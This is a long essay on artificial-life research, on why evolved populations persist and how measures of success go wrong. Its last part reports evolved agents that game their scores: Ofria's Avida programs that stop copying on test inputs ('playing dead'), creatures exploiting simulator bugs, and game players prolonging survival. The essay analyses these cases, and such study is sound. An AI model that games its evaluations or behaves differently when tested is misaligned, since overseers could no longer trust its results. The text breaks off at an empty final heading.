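Kelly explained Ackley's result by saying that the handcrafted genes lacked the robustness of evolved ones. The best support for this comes from Avida, where a person wrote the program that the populations descended from. In *Design of Evolvable Computer Languages*, Ofria, Adami and Collier (2002) made every possible single mutation in a genome and counted the share that did no harm. For the hand-written ancestor, the share was one in 200, which they blamed on "the clumsy human design". Evolution then raised robustness well above that level in all five programming languages they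 tried.

Some of the gain in robustness came from unused code. Robustness correlated closely with genome length, and a mutation in an unused instruction does no damage. A short, tidy hand-written program has few such instructions. But Wilke and Adami report that even when they held genome length fixed, programs at high mutation rates became more robust, usually by giving up some copying speed.

How the programs managed this is less clear. Wilke and Adami suspect that the programs gained backup instructions and lost some highly tuned functions. In *Evolution of robustness in digital organisms*, Edlund and Adami found that under heavy mutation, often up to 30 per cent of mutations became harmless. The effects of different mutations also became more independent, as if the program's vital parts had separated.

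*Reducing Epistasis and Pleiotropy Can Avoid the Survival of the Flattest Tragedy* supports the same conclusion. Simulated organisms whose genes affect their traits indirectly became more robust when genes depended less on one another and each gene affected fewer traits. An edit that works only if several weights in a network have exactly the right values would make creatures less robust. It might produce an excellent creature but leave most of that creature's children worse off.

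Evolution can also favour a fragile shortcut. The Avida ancestor calculated its own length by searching for a marker at its end, a method that still worked if a mutation added or removed an instruction. In the standard language, only 18 per cent of the evolved populations kept a flexible method like this. Most of the others used a shortcut, typically finding the middle of the program and doubling the distance to it. This saved copying time but made later changes in length much harder. Ofria and colleagues found that populations that adopted such shortcuts early ended up with lower fitness.

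### Robustness in small populations

A smaller population is also exposed to slower damage from genetic drift, which is random change in how common different genomes are. Selection removes even slightly worse genomes from a large population, but chance has more influence in a small one, so a slightly harmful mutation can spread to every member.

In *Evolution of drift robustness in small populations*, LaBar and Adami (2017) evolved 100 Avida populations of 100 programs and 100 populations of 10,000 for 100,000 generations, then took the most common genome from each. The genomes from the large populations were fitter. Their median fitness was 2.05 times the ancestor's, while the median for the small populations was 1.85 times. But about 31 per cent of the possible mutations to the genomes from the large populations were slightly harmful, compared with 11 per cent for those from the small populations.

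LaBar and Adami then moved every genome into populations of 50 and let them evolve for another 1,000 generations. Genomes from small populations lost a median of 1 per cent of their fitness, while the better genomes, from large populations, lost 6 per cent.

LaBar and Adami argue that small populations can't keep an advantage built from many small improvements, because drift keeps undoing some of them. Such populations can keep an advantage built from a few large improvements, because selection quickly removes any mutation that breaks one of these. Unlike in survival of the flattest, the sturdier genomes don't have to outcompete the others, because small populations can't maintain the others anyway.

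Their mathematical model gives the population size below which this happens. In its simplest form, with one intermediate step on the way to the fitter genome, that size is

1 + ln(1/κ)/(2ε)

Here ε is the fitness given up for robustness, and κ is the rate of helpful mutations divided by their average benefit. If κ is 0.01 and the robust genome is 1 per cent less fit, populations below about 231 should end up with the robust genome. If it is 5 per cent less fit, the threshold falls to about 47, so a population of moderate size should end up with the robust genome only if the loss of fitness is small.

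Other results on population size are mixed. The abstract of *Effects of Population Size and Mutation Rate* (Elena, Wilke and colleagues, 2007) describes two rival expectations. One is that selection for robustness should be weak in small populations, as selection generally is. The other is that small populations should favour anything that masks harmful mutations, because they can't remove those mutations efficiently.

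*The effect of genetic robustness on evolvability in digital organisms* reports a test with three mutation rates and populations of 100, 1,000 and 50,000. Higher mutation rates led to more robust programs. Population size had no direct effect in that test, though it mattered in combination with the mutation rate. The disagreement with LaBar and Adami may be smaller than it looks, because the main difference they found was in slightly harmful mutations, and an overall measure of robustness can miss that.

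Studies also disagree about whether population size affects the mutation rate at which slow, robust strains start to win. *Critical Mutation Rate Has an Exponential Dependence on Population Size* reports that it does, but Comas and colleagues tested sizes from 250 to 10,000 and found no consistent relationship across their 12 pairs of strains.

Very small populations can die out from accumulated mutations. In another Avida experiment, 47 of 100 populations of ten programs went extinct within 250,000 generations, compared with 1 of 100 populations of twenty and none with thirty or more. *Different Evolutionary Paths to Complexity for Small and Large Populations* attributes the extinctions to large genomes that collected harmful mutations until no offspring could survive.

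If Ackley's edited creatures were few for some other reason, their genomes might also have begun to decay. They came from evolved stock that had kept up larger numbers, and LaBar and Adami's results suggest that such genomes deteriorate most when numbers fall. But a loss of 6 per cent over 1,000 generations is slow, and would hardly explain a gap that Ackley noticed while he was watching, or his guess that the creatures would last no more than 300 generations.

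### Which could explain Ackley's creatures?

In the food model, an extra resource raises the population. This counts against overuse as the explanation, although overuse seems likely because Ackley had edited the creatures to use more of what their world contained.

In the grass-like world with a = 0.02 and 40 agents, adding a second food with the same growth rate, capacity and foraging rate raises the population to 45, with each food settling at 100. Even if the agents eat the new food down to almost nothing, the population only falls back to 40. For overuse to leave fewer creatures than before, Ackley's edits must also have made them eat more of their old food, and that food must have grown back from what they left.

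In a likelier variant, the edited creatures burned more energy because they walked further to reach the extra resources. Kelly writes in *Out of Control* that the evolved creatures got what they needed "with minimum effort". If each edited creature needed 8 units of food instead of 4, the grass-like world would support 30 creatures instead of 40, and the world with sprouting plants would support 15. The edited creatures could still have scored well as individuals.

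Shared risk fits Kelly's account least well. A population that swings widely should sometimes be high, but Kelly says the edited creatures' numbers were "always lower". They also never died out, so their population must have been able to recover from low points. A milder version of the example would allow for recovery. If the population multiplies by 1.9 in a good season and 0.6 in a bad one, and the world holds at most 100 creatures, one bad season reduces a full population to 60 and a second reduces it to 36. A good season then brings it back to 68. This population would average well below 100 and might well look endangered, but it would still return to 100 from time to time.

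Damage by mutation fits Kelly's description better than overuse or shared risk does. It allows for superb individuals, because the creatures Ackley edited had intact genomes, and for a population that is always smaller. It also doesn't depend on a particular rule for how plants grow. But the damage may have been too small to explain the result. A slight change to one weight in a network may do much less harm than replacing an instruction in a program, and learning might have repaired some faults in the creatures' inherited behaviour.

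Three measurements would separate the main explanations:

| Explanation | Food density, compared with the unedited creatures' world | Numbers over time | With mutation switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overuse of food | Lower | Steadily low | The gap remains |
| Shared risk | Rises after each crash, then falls | Wide swings | The gap remains |
| Damage by mutation | Higher | Steadily low | The gap closes |

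Kelly reports none of these measurements, so any choice between the explanations is a judgement about plausibility.

Food density would be the easiest measure to record, since the program already has to track every plant. It wouldn't be enough by itself, because creatures that needed more food for extra walking would also leave more of it uneaten. The run without mutation would separate the two explanations. If the extra walking caused the gap, the gap would remain, because the walking would take just as much food.

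In that run, the edited and unedited creatures would have to live in separate worlds. Ackley's creatures could also reproduce by mixing their genomes, and a child of one edited and one unedited parent might inherit half of an edit that worked only as a whole. Each world would have to start with copies of a single genome, so that mixing changed nothing. Mutation would also have to stop in both worlds at the same moment, and the count should begin only after the creatures already born with damaged genomes had died.

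## Does natural selection itself favour populations that last?

Kelly also concludes from Ackley's story, in *Out of Control*, that the handcrafted genes suited individuals, while evolved ones "suited the species to the max". If he is right, evolution should tend to produce agents that leave enough food for the rest, and a designer who makes each agent greedier undoes this. But agents live and breed as individuals, and it isn't obvious how selection among them could favour what is good for the species.

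### A greedy mutant among restrained agents

In the earlier example of food that grows back like grass, a faster forager's descendants replaced the slower agents even though the population then shrank. Any mutant that forages even slightly faster than the residents has some advantage, because the total number of agents doesn't affect which line spreads.

This can happen repeatedly. In that example, a foraging rate of 0.008 supports the largest population, 62.5 agents. Mutants with rates of 0.02, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.16 could each replace the strain before them, and the population would fall to 40, 22.5, 11.9 and then 6.1. The decline stops only if faster foraging has a drawback for the individual, for example because sharper senses burn more energy. Gutiérrez Al‐Khudhairy and Rossberg (2022), in *Evolution of prudent predation in complex food webs*, point out that simple models often have to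 include such a drawback to keep foraging rates from rising until the food is gone.

The ecologist Lawrence Slobodkin proposed that predators evolve to be prudent, catching enough prey to live on but not so much that they endanger their own population. John Maynard Smith and Montgomery Slatkin objected that this would require group selection, in which restrained groups do better than greedy ones, and that such selection was unlikely to occur. *The Meaning of Death*, an article on parasites that kill themselves, gives the standard view that selection adapts individuals, and adapts groups only in exceptional circumstances, because competition inside a group usually destroys the gains from cooperation.

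By this reasoning, evolution should have given Ackley's creatures the trait he added, provided that creatures with the trait left more descendants. Perhaps no short series of mutations led to it. Or perhaps the edited creatures scored well without leaving more descendants, because many of their children inherited a broken version of the edit. In either case, the larger numbers of the evolved creatures would have nothing to do with restraint.

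### Adapting to extinction

Selection among individuals can wipe out a population. Biologists call this evolutionary suicide, which *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks* (2018) defines as evolution that drives a population beyond the range in which it can survive.

Microbes in soil provide a clear example. They release enzymes that break down dead matter into dissolved food, which any microbe nearby can absorb. In the model in *A multi-scale eco-evolutionary model of cooperation*, each microbe spends a share φ of its resources on enzymes and the rest on growth. A mutant that spends a smaller share, φ′, absorbs as much food as its neighbours and has more left for growth. If the residents' births just match their deaths, the mutant's births exceed its deaths by a factor of

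(1 − φ′)/(1 − φ)

Suppose the residents spend 20 per cent on enzymes and a mutant spends 10 per cent. The factor is 0.9/0.8, so the mutant has 12.5 per cent more births than deaths and takes over. A mutant that spends 5 per cent can then replace it, with a factor of 0.95/0.9, or about 1.06. Spending less is an advantage however little the residents already spend. As spending falls, the supply of dissolved food shrinks, and below a certain level of spending the microbes can no longer replace those that die. In a small population, chance sometimes lets a mutant that spends more take over, which can delay extinction.

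A population may collapse with little warning. *Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores in life‐history intraguild predation systems* describes a fold bifurcation as a common route to collapse in models. The population has a stable size that it returns to after a disturbance, and a lower threshold below which it collapses. As the trait evolves, the two levels move together until they meet. After that, the population cannot sustain itself at any size, even though the last mutation may have been as small as all the others.

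Other models arrive at extinction differently:

- In *ESS for life-history traits of cooperating consumers facing cheating mutants* (2010), consumers divide each season between feeding and reproducing. A cooperative schedule can keep both consumers and food going for many seasons. The schedule that no mutant can beat always ends in the consumers' extinction, though the paper states this result without deriving it.
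- In *Evolution of Site-Selection Stabilizes Population Dynamics*, individuals evolve rules for choosing where to settle. This usually makes the population steadier. But if the population can't recover once it is too small, evolution can change its swings until one of them takes it below that level.
- *Extinction in complex communities as driven by adaptive dynamics* (2021) cites work from 1994 by Hiroyuki Matsuda and Peter Abrams on "timid consumers", which die out because of changes in how much effort they put into foraging and into avoiding predators. Ackley's creatures had to balance the same two activities.

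There is little evidence from living organisms. The paper on cannibalism notes that experimenters have given evolutionary suicide little attention. *Approaches to Macroevolution* lists candidate traits that help individuals but may raise their species' risk of extinction, including large bodies in mammals and self-fertilisation in plants. The models do show that natural selection has no general tendency to preserve populations, so Kelly's moral can't be a law.

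### What changes when food is local

All the arguments for greed so far assume a well-mixed world, where every agent draws on the same food. In a spatial world, a greedy agent's children start life on ground that their parent has already stripped of food.

Stacey, Gros and Bar-Yam (2011), in *Eco-Evolutionary Feedback in Host-Pathogen Spatial Dynamics*, tested the difference on a grid of 250 by 250 cells. A cell is empty, contains food or contains a consumer together with its food. In each time step:

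1. Food spreads into each neighbouring empty cell with a probability of 10 per cent.
2. A consumer puts a child into each neighbouring food cell with a probability that it inherited from its parent. This probability is its greed.
3. A consumer dies with a probability of 20 per cent and leaves its cell empty.

Consumers face no penalty for greed, and mutation can raise or lower it slightly at birth. In a well-mixed version, average greed rises to 1, the maximum, as expected from the invasion argument. On the grid, it settles at about 0.33, whether it starts above or below that value.

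To see why, the team released mutants with a greed of 0.45 among consumers whose greed was fixed at 0.33. For about 74 generations, the mutant lines were more likely to be alive than the native lines. After that they were less likely to be, because they had used up the food in their own patch. The team calls this effect descendant-shading.

The team also ran a control in which the program swapped pairs of isolated consumers with matching neighbours, such as a native and a mutant that each had three food cells and one empty cell beside them. A swap leaves the immediate surroundings of both unchanged but moves the mutant away from the region its ancestors have stripped of food. Another experiment used a random network, where each cell's four neighbours can be anywhere, so no part of the world is far from any other.

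| World | Successful invasions by greedy mutants, per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary grid | 0 |
| Grid with exchanges | 1,425 |
| Random network | 2,233 |

Zero successes in 10,000 attempts is weak evidence by itself. A neutral mutant takes over a population of N about once in N attempts, so if a tenth of the 62,500 cells held consumers, chance alone would produce only one or two successes. The contrast with the other two worlds is much stronger evidence, because the same mutants often take over there, where they can escape the damage.

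### Dying early

Werfel, Ingber and Bar-Yam (2015) model a more extreme form of restraint in *Theory and associated phenomenology for intrinsic mortality arising from natural selection*. Their grid is similar, but a consumer can also inherit a chance of dying before it has used up its food. The food then stays in the cell, where a neighbour's child can use it. Dying this way doesn't benefit the individual, yet consumers evolved limited lifespans in every combination of food growth and consumption they tried with the basic model.

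They then released single invaders, at least 100,000 times for each pairing. "Mortal" consumers here are those whose line can evolve an early death, and "immortal" ones can die only by running out of food. These are the results for one middling setting:

| Invader | Residents | Successes per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Mortal | Immortal | 2,380 |
| Mortal | Mortal | 5 |
| Immortal | Immortal | 14 |
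| Immortal | Mortal | 0 |

Immortal invaders never took over a mortal population in several million attempts across all settings. Mortal invaders of mortal populations succeeded about 6 times in 100,000 on average. At that rate, the immortals would have succeeded more than a hundred times.

The mortal populations also persisted more reliably. Werfel and colleagues combined five rates of food growth with five rates of consumption. In 8 of the 25 combinations, immortal populations died out even on a grid of 2,000 by 2,000 cells. Mortal populations persisted in all 25, and in 24 of them a grid of 250 by 250 was enough. In this model, at least, selection produces a trait that helps populations last, and selection acts through the success of distant descendants.

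Werfel and Bar-Yam (2004), in *The evolution of reproductive restraint through social communication*, found that consumers in a similar world evolved to reproduce less when they received a signal that implied overcrowding.

### Objections to the spatial models

The oldest objection is that an individual can cheat by living longer and eating the food that others leave behind when they die early. Werfel and colleagues accept that such cheats do well at first, and in some simulations longer-lived mutants kept their advantage for hundreds of generations. The advantage disappears when the mutants' descendants run short of food.

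The biologist George Williams argued more generally that explanations based on the good of a group need complicated assumptions and should be replaced by simpler ones where those are sufficient. His rule applies well to Ackley's creatures, because if their edited genomes were simply fragile, that would explain their low numbers without assuming any restraint in the evolved stock.

The objection that restraint needs group selection is somewhat weaker than it was. Gutiérrez Al‐Khudhairy and Rossberg argue that group selection and kin selection, the widely accepted idea that selection favours helping relatives, are largely two mathematical descriptions of the same process. They are more concerned that models with one consumer and one kind of food predict that consumers will repeatedly multiply in a place, eat all the food there and disappear. Ecologists see this in nature, but mostly as a curiosity.

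Their own model avoids those cycles by giving consumers several kinds of food. It begins with 10 consumer species and 20 food species, and new species keep arriving. An aggressive consumer destroys its best food and survives on poorer kinds, which leaves it vulnerable to extinction when the community later changes. This resembles Kelly's description of the edited creatures, which used extra resources and were "always endangered" without dying out. The resemblance is probably limited, because plants in the rebuilt version of Ackley's world sprout without parents, so no creature can permanently destroy a kind of food.

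How far creatures spread also matters. When Werfel and colleagues let consumers send their offspring far across the grid, early death no longer evolved, because the world was in effect well mixed. Ackley's creatures could walk, and in the rebuilt version a full energy store is enough for about 333 steps on a grid 100 cells wide. A creature that walked straight could cross the grid three times, while one that turned at random would typically end up about 18 cells away. Whether a family had to live with the damage it did would therefore depend on how its members moved.

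### The survivor filter

There is another way for evolved populations to look as though they suit the species. Experimenters mostly study populations that are still alive.

An experimenter might run 100 separate worlds, 50 with restrained agents and 50 with greedy ones. If 40 per cent of the restrained worlds and 10 per cent of the greedy ones survive until the experimenter checks them, 20 restrained worlds and 5 greedy ones remain, so 80 per cent of the surviving worlds are restrained. No restrained agent has outcompeted a greedy one, because the two kinds never met. If the experimenter waits as long again and the odds stay the same, on average 8 restrained worlds and 0.5 greedy ones will remain, and the restrained share will rise to about 94 per cent.

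The filter can also work against selection inside the worlds. If greedy mutants take over half of the restrained worlds early on, 25 worlds are restrained and 75 are greedy. Of these, 10 restrained worlds and 7.5 greedy ones survive. Restrained worlds are still a majority of the survivors, at 57 per cent, although selection inside the worlds favoured greed.

The filter only changes which existing populations are left to look at. Unlike ordinary selection, it doesn't build anything up unless the surviving populations start new ones.

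### Sixteen plants from a surviving world

Biomaker CA, a simulator from Google Research, shows how hard it can be to separate the filter from evolution. *Biomaker CA* (Randazzo and Mordvintsev, 2023) describes worlds in which plants grow cell by cell on a grid. Roots take nutrients from earth and leaves take them from air, and a flower can produce a seed with a mutated genome. The worlds have no fitness function inside them. A random genome almost never yields a fertile plant, so Randazzo and Mordvintsev designed a basic starting genome by hand.

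In Randazzo and Mordvintsev's harshest world, called pestilence, plants live for at most 300 steps. The best version of the hand-designed start died out within 1,000 steps in 7 of 16 runs. They then picked a run with plants still alive after 6,200 steps, randomly took 16 different genomes from it and started a new world with each. Only one of these worlds died out.

The designers also evolved genomes by selecting them from outside the world, using fitness functions they had written. One function added up the plant cells alive over a run and subtracted a million points if the population died out. Another tested each plant alone and rewarded it for keeping to 50 cells and for producing viable seeds. They chose 50 partly because small plants seemed to survive more easily in that world.

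| Starting genome | Extinct within 1,000 steps | Plant cells, totalled over the run |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed | 7 of 16 | 171,625 |
| Taken from the surviving run | 1 of 16 | 210,994 |
| Evolved with a penalty for extinction | 0 of 16 | 250,387 |
| Evolved alone, to keep to 50 cells | 0 of 16 | 216,552 |

The drop from seven extinctions to one is probably real. If both kinds of genome were equally good, a difference this large would appear about 4 per cent of the time. But there are too few runs to tell whether the last two rows are any safer than the second.

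Randazzo and Mordvintsev conclude that the plants evolved by themselves to become fitter. That may well be true, but all 16 genomes came from one run, which they chose because it had survived. They describe the starting genomes as randomly initialised, so some runs may have started with better ones. Suppose half of all starting genomes have an 80 per cent risk of extinction in every 1,000 steps, and the other half have a 7.5 per cent risk. The average is 43.75 per cent, exactly the rate for the hand-designed start. After 6,000 steps, nearly all the surviving populations would be of the safer kind. New worlds started from them would die out 7.5 per cent of the time, which is close to one in 16, even if no population had improved within its world.

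Retesting the genome that the surviving run started with would help settle this, as would testing genomes taken at step 500 from many runs, including those that later died out. If plants from the runs that died out had improved as much as the others, the improvement would be due to selection inside the worlds.

Biomaker also shows that a short test of persistence can mislead. In another world, called sideways, no population died out within 1,000 steps, but between 19 and 81 per cent did within 10,000, depending on how the plants' behaviour and mutations worked. Dead plants gradually changed where the earth lay, and after some 38,000 steps of one run, the world had become a huge heap of soil and life was about to end.

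### Ackley's evolved stock

The survivor filter is the most likely of these effects to have shaped the creatures that Ackley edited. He worked with creatures from long-lived, successful populations, and most populations in his kind of world don't last that long. In the rebuilt version, only 479 of 4,000 populations that both evolved and learned were alive at step 2,000. Ackley and Littman also followed one population far beyond their usual time limit, and they already considered it well adapted.

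If the filter had picked out an unusually durable population, Ackley's result would be less surprising. Most changes to something unusually good make it worse unless they target the quality that made it good, and Ackley's changes targeted unused resources. This explanation doesn't require the evolved creatures to have been restrained, since their durability might have come from robust genomes or from skill at avoiding carnivores.

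Evolved restraint is possible but has less in its favour. Kelly says the evolved creatures got what they needed "with minimum effort", which sounds restrained, but saving effort also benefits the individual. They lived for 25,000 steps, whereas the simulations by Werfel and colleagues evolved early deaths. If the plants sprouted without parents, as in the rebuilt version, stripped ground would recover sooner and a greedy family would do its descendants less harm. This doesn't rule out restraint, because shorter lives also evolved in a version of Werfel and colleagues' simulations where food appeared spontaneously.

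To test for the filter, Ackley would have needed to record every population he started and when it went extinct, and to save some of its genomes along the way. He could then have started new worlds with genomes from failed and successful populations to see how much of the difference between them was there from the beginning.

A test for restraint would need the position and parent of every creature and a map of the plants. These records would show whether greedy families grew quickly and then starved on ground they had stripped. Ackley could also have moved creatures to random places at regular intervals, as Stacey and colleagues did in their exchanges. If local food shortages had been limiting greed, the relocated population should have become greedier over the generations.

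He could also have repeatedly released a single edited creature among the evolved ones and counted its descendants. He would have had to keep counting for a long time, because in the world that Stacey and colleagues built, a count that stopped after 50 generations would have made the greedy mutants look like the winners.

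## What goes wrong when designers write the measure of success instead of the behaviour?

A mistake in the measure of success may be harder to notice than a mistake in the behaviour, because the scores still go up. Designers are tempted to write only the measure when nobody knows what good behaviour would look like.

### Agents that learned not to mate

In *Learning benefits evolution if sex gives pleasure*, Griffioen, Smit and Eiben set the reward for each action to the energy that the agent gained or lost by it. This reward looks safe because agents in their simulated world, NEW TIES, die when they run out of energy.

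The world is a grid of 200 by 200 cells that starts with 500 agents, 8,000 edible plants and 10,000 poisonous ones. Each time step counts as a day. Agents can breed from the age of 1,000 days and die by 7,300 days at the latest. In the first experiment, a poisonous plant drained twice as much energy as an edible one supplied. All the agents started with the same controller, which made them look for food but didn't help them choose between edible and poisonous plants.

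An agent's survival depends on that choice. If it eats whatever it meets, it will eat about 10 poisonous plants for every 8 edible ones. A poisonous plant takes away twice the energy an edible one provides, so those 18 meals leave the agent with a net loss equal to the energy of 12 edible plants. At least two-thirds of its meals must be edible for it to break even, and more than that to cover the energy it uses to move.

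The controller is a decision tree, a series of questions such as "is there a plant ahead?" that ends in a choice between actions. Each action has an inherited weight and a learned weight. Evolution changes the inherited weights and rearranges the trees, while learning changes only the learned weights, which start at zero and don't pass to children. Agents also try actions at random, half the time at birth and 5 per cent of the time from the age of 2,000 days.

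To mate, an agent makes a proposal to another agent within reach. If the other accepts, each parent gives a third of its energy to the child. Here are invented figures for an agent that has 900 units:

| Action | Change in energy, and so the reward |
|---|---|
| Eat an edible plant | +50 |
| Rest | −1 |
| Walk | −2 |
| Eat a poisonous plant | −100 |
| Mate | −300 |

An agent that learns from these rewards will rate mating as the worst thing it can do. That is correct in terms of energy, but the rewards don't count having a child as a gain.

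Selection favoured agents that bred, but it could do little to fix this because the formula that combined the two weights limited the effect of inherited preferences. The formula converted the learned and inherited weights into shares between 0 and 1, *l* and *g*, and made the chance of an action proportional to *l*(1 + *g*). Even the strongest inherited preference could only double the effect of what the agent had learned. If the learned weight for mating was negative, the agent ignored mating whenever another action had a positive weight. If all the weights were negative, it chose the action with the least negative one. Even an agent born with a strong preference for mating would therefore stop, apart from occasional random attempts, once experience had made its learned weight for mating negative.

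These are the results of the first experiment, in which runs lasted up to 30,000 days:

| Method | Reward for mating | Population |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution only | None | Died out after about 1,000 days |
| Evolution and learning | The energy lost | Nearly gone after 15,000 days |
| Evolution and learning | 0 | Survived |
| Evolution and learning | 10,000 | Survived |
| Evolution and learning | 1,000,000 | Survived |

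With the energy-based reward, agents bred about once every 3,000 days, but the average agent was only 1,000 days old. They bred at all because they had to try mating to learn that it lowered their reward, and even after that they sometimes chose it at random.

In the last three rows, a fixed reward for mating replaced the energy loss in the learning signal, though each parent still lost a third of its energy. A reward of zero was enough to save the population, because nearly every other action had a negative reward and only eating an edible plant had a positive one. Larger rewards led to more mating. With a reward of 1,000,000, the agents' choice of food also improved faster than with 10,000. Griffioen and colleagues compare the added reward to sexual pleasure, which makes mating attractive to an animal whatever its disadvantages.

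The top row makes evolution look worse than it should. The first agents started at random ages of up to a year, so the oldest could breed from about day 635, and a child born that day couldn't breed until day 1,635. By then the population had been dead for more than 600 days, so evolution had barely started. The result shows that learning can keep a first generation alive long enough to breed, but it shows little about what evolution could have done with more time.

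### Surviving by doing nothing

During the first 1,000 days, about the same share of meals was edible in every version of the experiment, so the learning agents did not survive by choosing better food. The team counted their actions and found that they often chose to do nothing. This was sensible because the average meal lost them energy, but telling the plants apart would have served them better.

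Griffioen and colleagues see a drawback, known as the hiding effect, in letting agents learn. Selection can remove a bad genome only if the agent carrying it does badly. An agent that inherits a poor controller may learn to do well enough to pass that controller on to its children.

The team needed a world where populations could survive by evolution alone in order to measure the drawback. In a second experiment, a poisonous plant drained only as much energy as an edible one supplied, so an agent lost no energy on food overall if half its meals were edible. Populations now survived with or without learning, and those that only evolved improved their choice of food faster and built up more energy than those that also learned.

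Hiding may not be the only reason evolution was slower. The learning agents also mated much less often, and this difference appeared within the first 5,000 days, before the two kinds of population differed in size or choice of food. With fewer births, evolution has fewer new genomes to select from, so it would have been slower even if learning had hidden nothing. The team attributes the lower birth rate to learners dividing their time between eating and mating, since both bring rewards, while evolution mainly favours mating. Separating the two effects would require holding the number of births equal.

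In the second experiment, the team also limited the population to about 2,000 agents to save computing time, by making mating fail above that number. The populations that only evolved reached this limit with huge stores of energy, and after a while they became worse at choosing food. An agent with that much energy gains little from eating well. It gains more from being ready to mate when a death makes room for a birth, and agents evolved that did little else. The limit had unintentionally changed which behaviour selection favoured.

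The same hiding effect saved the populations in one world and slowed their improvement in the other. The right size for the mating reward presumably also depends on the world, and the team suggests letting that size evolve.

### Falling over instead of walking

In NEW TIES, a wrong measure kills the population, so the mistake is hard to miss, but a mistake in a written fitness function often looks like success at first. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand stories of surprising results, chosen from more than 90 submissions. Researchers sent in these stories because they were surprising, so the collection can't show how common such mistakes are, but it is much better evidence of how they happen.

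In 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks. He hoped they would move across land using limbs or snakelike movements, and he scored each one on its average ground speed over a ten-second life. At first, he got tall, rigid creatures that fell over, some somersaulting to travel further.

Taller bodies scored higher because they moved further when they fell, as a rough calculation shows. If a stiff pole tips over without slipping, its middle moves sideways by half the pole's length. A 2-metre pole moves 1 metre and a 20-metre pole moves 10. Over ten seconds, those are average speeds of 0.1 and 1 metre per second. A mutation that makes the body taller raises the score at once, while a working leg needs several parts that move together. Sims solved the problem by letting each creature settle before the scoring began.

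Peter Krcah had a similar problem when he bred creatures to jump, and his first repair failed. He began by scoring the greatest height that a creature's centre of gravity reached. Most of the winners did jump, by about 7 centimetres, but some were tall towers that stood still. He then changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground. Some creatures now scored nearly ten times as high. When he watched them, he saw a heavy head on a long, thin pole that kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, swinging the foot high into the air.

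Both of Krcah's scores rewarded a tall body. He could have closed this gap by measuring, at every moment, the height of whichever block was lowest. A creature that fell on its head would have scored nothing, because its head would have been on the ground. But this score would still have relied on accurate simulated physics. In Sims's own jumping experiments, some creatures knocked two corners of their bodies together in a way that triggered an error in the program and threw them into the air, which any measure of height would have counted as a jump.

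### A landing with no force

The clearest case of an exploited bug comes from Robert Feldt, who in 1997 evolved software to brake aircraft as they land on a carrier. The aircraft's hook catches a cable that runs to two drums, and the software decides how hard to brake the drums. Feldt wanted the stop to be quick and smooth, so his score favoured low stress on the aircraft, the hook, the cable and the pilot. He expected to need many generations, but solutions with nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers.

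These solutions were bad. The simulator stored forces as numbers of limited size, and a number that was too large rolled over to zero, as a four-digit mileage counter does after 9,999. An enormous force on the aircraft could therefore count as zero in the score. Feldt had described what he wanted quite well and would have had little reason to change his score, but evolution selected solutions by the forces the simulator recorded, which could be wrong.

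He became suspicious because the solutions worked in very different ways but were all nearly perfect. That is unlikely on a hard problem unless something has made the problem easy.

### Organisms that stopped copying during the test

Charles Ofria, one of the researchers behind Avida, wasn't trying to improve anything. He wanted to study how self-copying programs become robust to mutation, and improvements in copying speed got in the way. So he set up a filter to remove them:

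1. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and put the mutant in a separate test environment.
2. It measured how fast the mutant copied itself there.
3. If the mutant was faster than its parent, the system deleted it. Otherwise the mutant went back into the population.

Ofria expected copying speeds to stop rising. They levelled off for a while and then rose again. The test environment gave every program the same inputs, and some programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. Lehman and colleagues describe them as "playing dead".

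A fast mutant that happened to stop copying on the test inputs stayed in the population, while one that kept copying was removed, so the programs didn't need to recognise that they were being tested. Ofria had meant to select against speed, but his filter did so only on those inputs, and speed was still an advantage everywhere else.

He then gave the test the same random inputs as the main world. This helped, but the programs still got faster. Certain tasks sped up their copying, and they evolved to perform these tasks only some of the time. A program that performed such a task half the time had an even chance of looking slow in the test.

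A program faced a 50 per cent risk of deletion only when it mutated, and its exact copies kept the extra speed without another test. Suppose such a program copies itself 1.5 times as fast as its rivals on average. Half of these mutants survive the test, and their numbers relative to the rivals then grow from 0.5 to 0.75 after one generation and to about 1.13 after two, which more than makes up for the loss.

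Ofria finally succeeded by dropping the separate test. He tracked copying rates along each line of descent in the main world and removed any program that copied itself faster than its ancestors had.

### Sparing the last alien

One alternative is to write no score at all and let survival decide. Schmidgall and Hays (2021) tried this with Atari games in *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence*. Their organisms are small neural networks that live in a row of cells and play the game. At each time step, every organism has some chance of placing a mutated copy of itself in a neighbouring cell, if that cell is empty. An organism that dies in the game disappears from the row, so organisms that live longer have more chances to copy themselves.

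In Space Invaders, the player controls a spaceship and shoots at aliens, which fire back. The evolved player shot every alien except one, then spent its time dodging that one's shots. One would expect a good survivor to shoot them all, since fewer aliens means less fire, but the game ends when the last alien dies, and the evolved player's life ended with the game.

An invented example shows how strong the incentive is. If an organism has a 1 in 1,000 chance of copying itself at each step, one that clears the screen in 2,000 steps can expect to make two copies. One that leaves the last alien alone and survives for 10,000 steps can expect to make ten, as long as there are empty cells for them.

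Other games produced similar results. In Boxing, a player won by landing 100 punches, and winning ended the match. The organisms that won fastest did well early on, but later ones that scored only when they had to and let the two-minute clock run out replaced them. In Pong, the organism died if the opponent scored. The organisms evolved to put the paddle in a position that made the computer opponent always return the ball to the same place, so they could stand still and the game never ended.

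Schmidgall and Hays had asked for survival and got it, so these results are mistakes only to someone who wants a player that wins. They still show that the designer of a world without a score has to decide what counts as death. In these games a victory counted as death, because the games were built to stop when somebody won. If a new wave of aliens had appeared after each victory, sparing the last alien would have been much less useful.

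Schmidgall and Hays tried a different remedy in Pong, requiring the organism to score points at regular intervals to stay alive. The endless rally disappeared. The next solution also exploited the computer opponent, but it would have satisfied a designer who wanted a winning player. The organism found a position in which the ball could bounce off the side of the paddle, so it never lost a point and sometimes won one.

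Such a requirement can also have loopholes. A simulated arm that had to touch a target to gain energy evolved to spin rapidly while folding and stretching, so it swept over every place the target could be. When the team made movement use up energy, the arm evolved the slow, precise reach they had expected.

The paper describes one solution per game, which the team says was the first it found. The team is therefore unlikely to have picked odd results on purpose, but one solution doesn't show how often a new run of Space Invaders would end with one alien alive.

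### Programs that pass the tests

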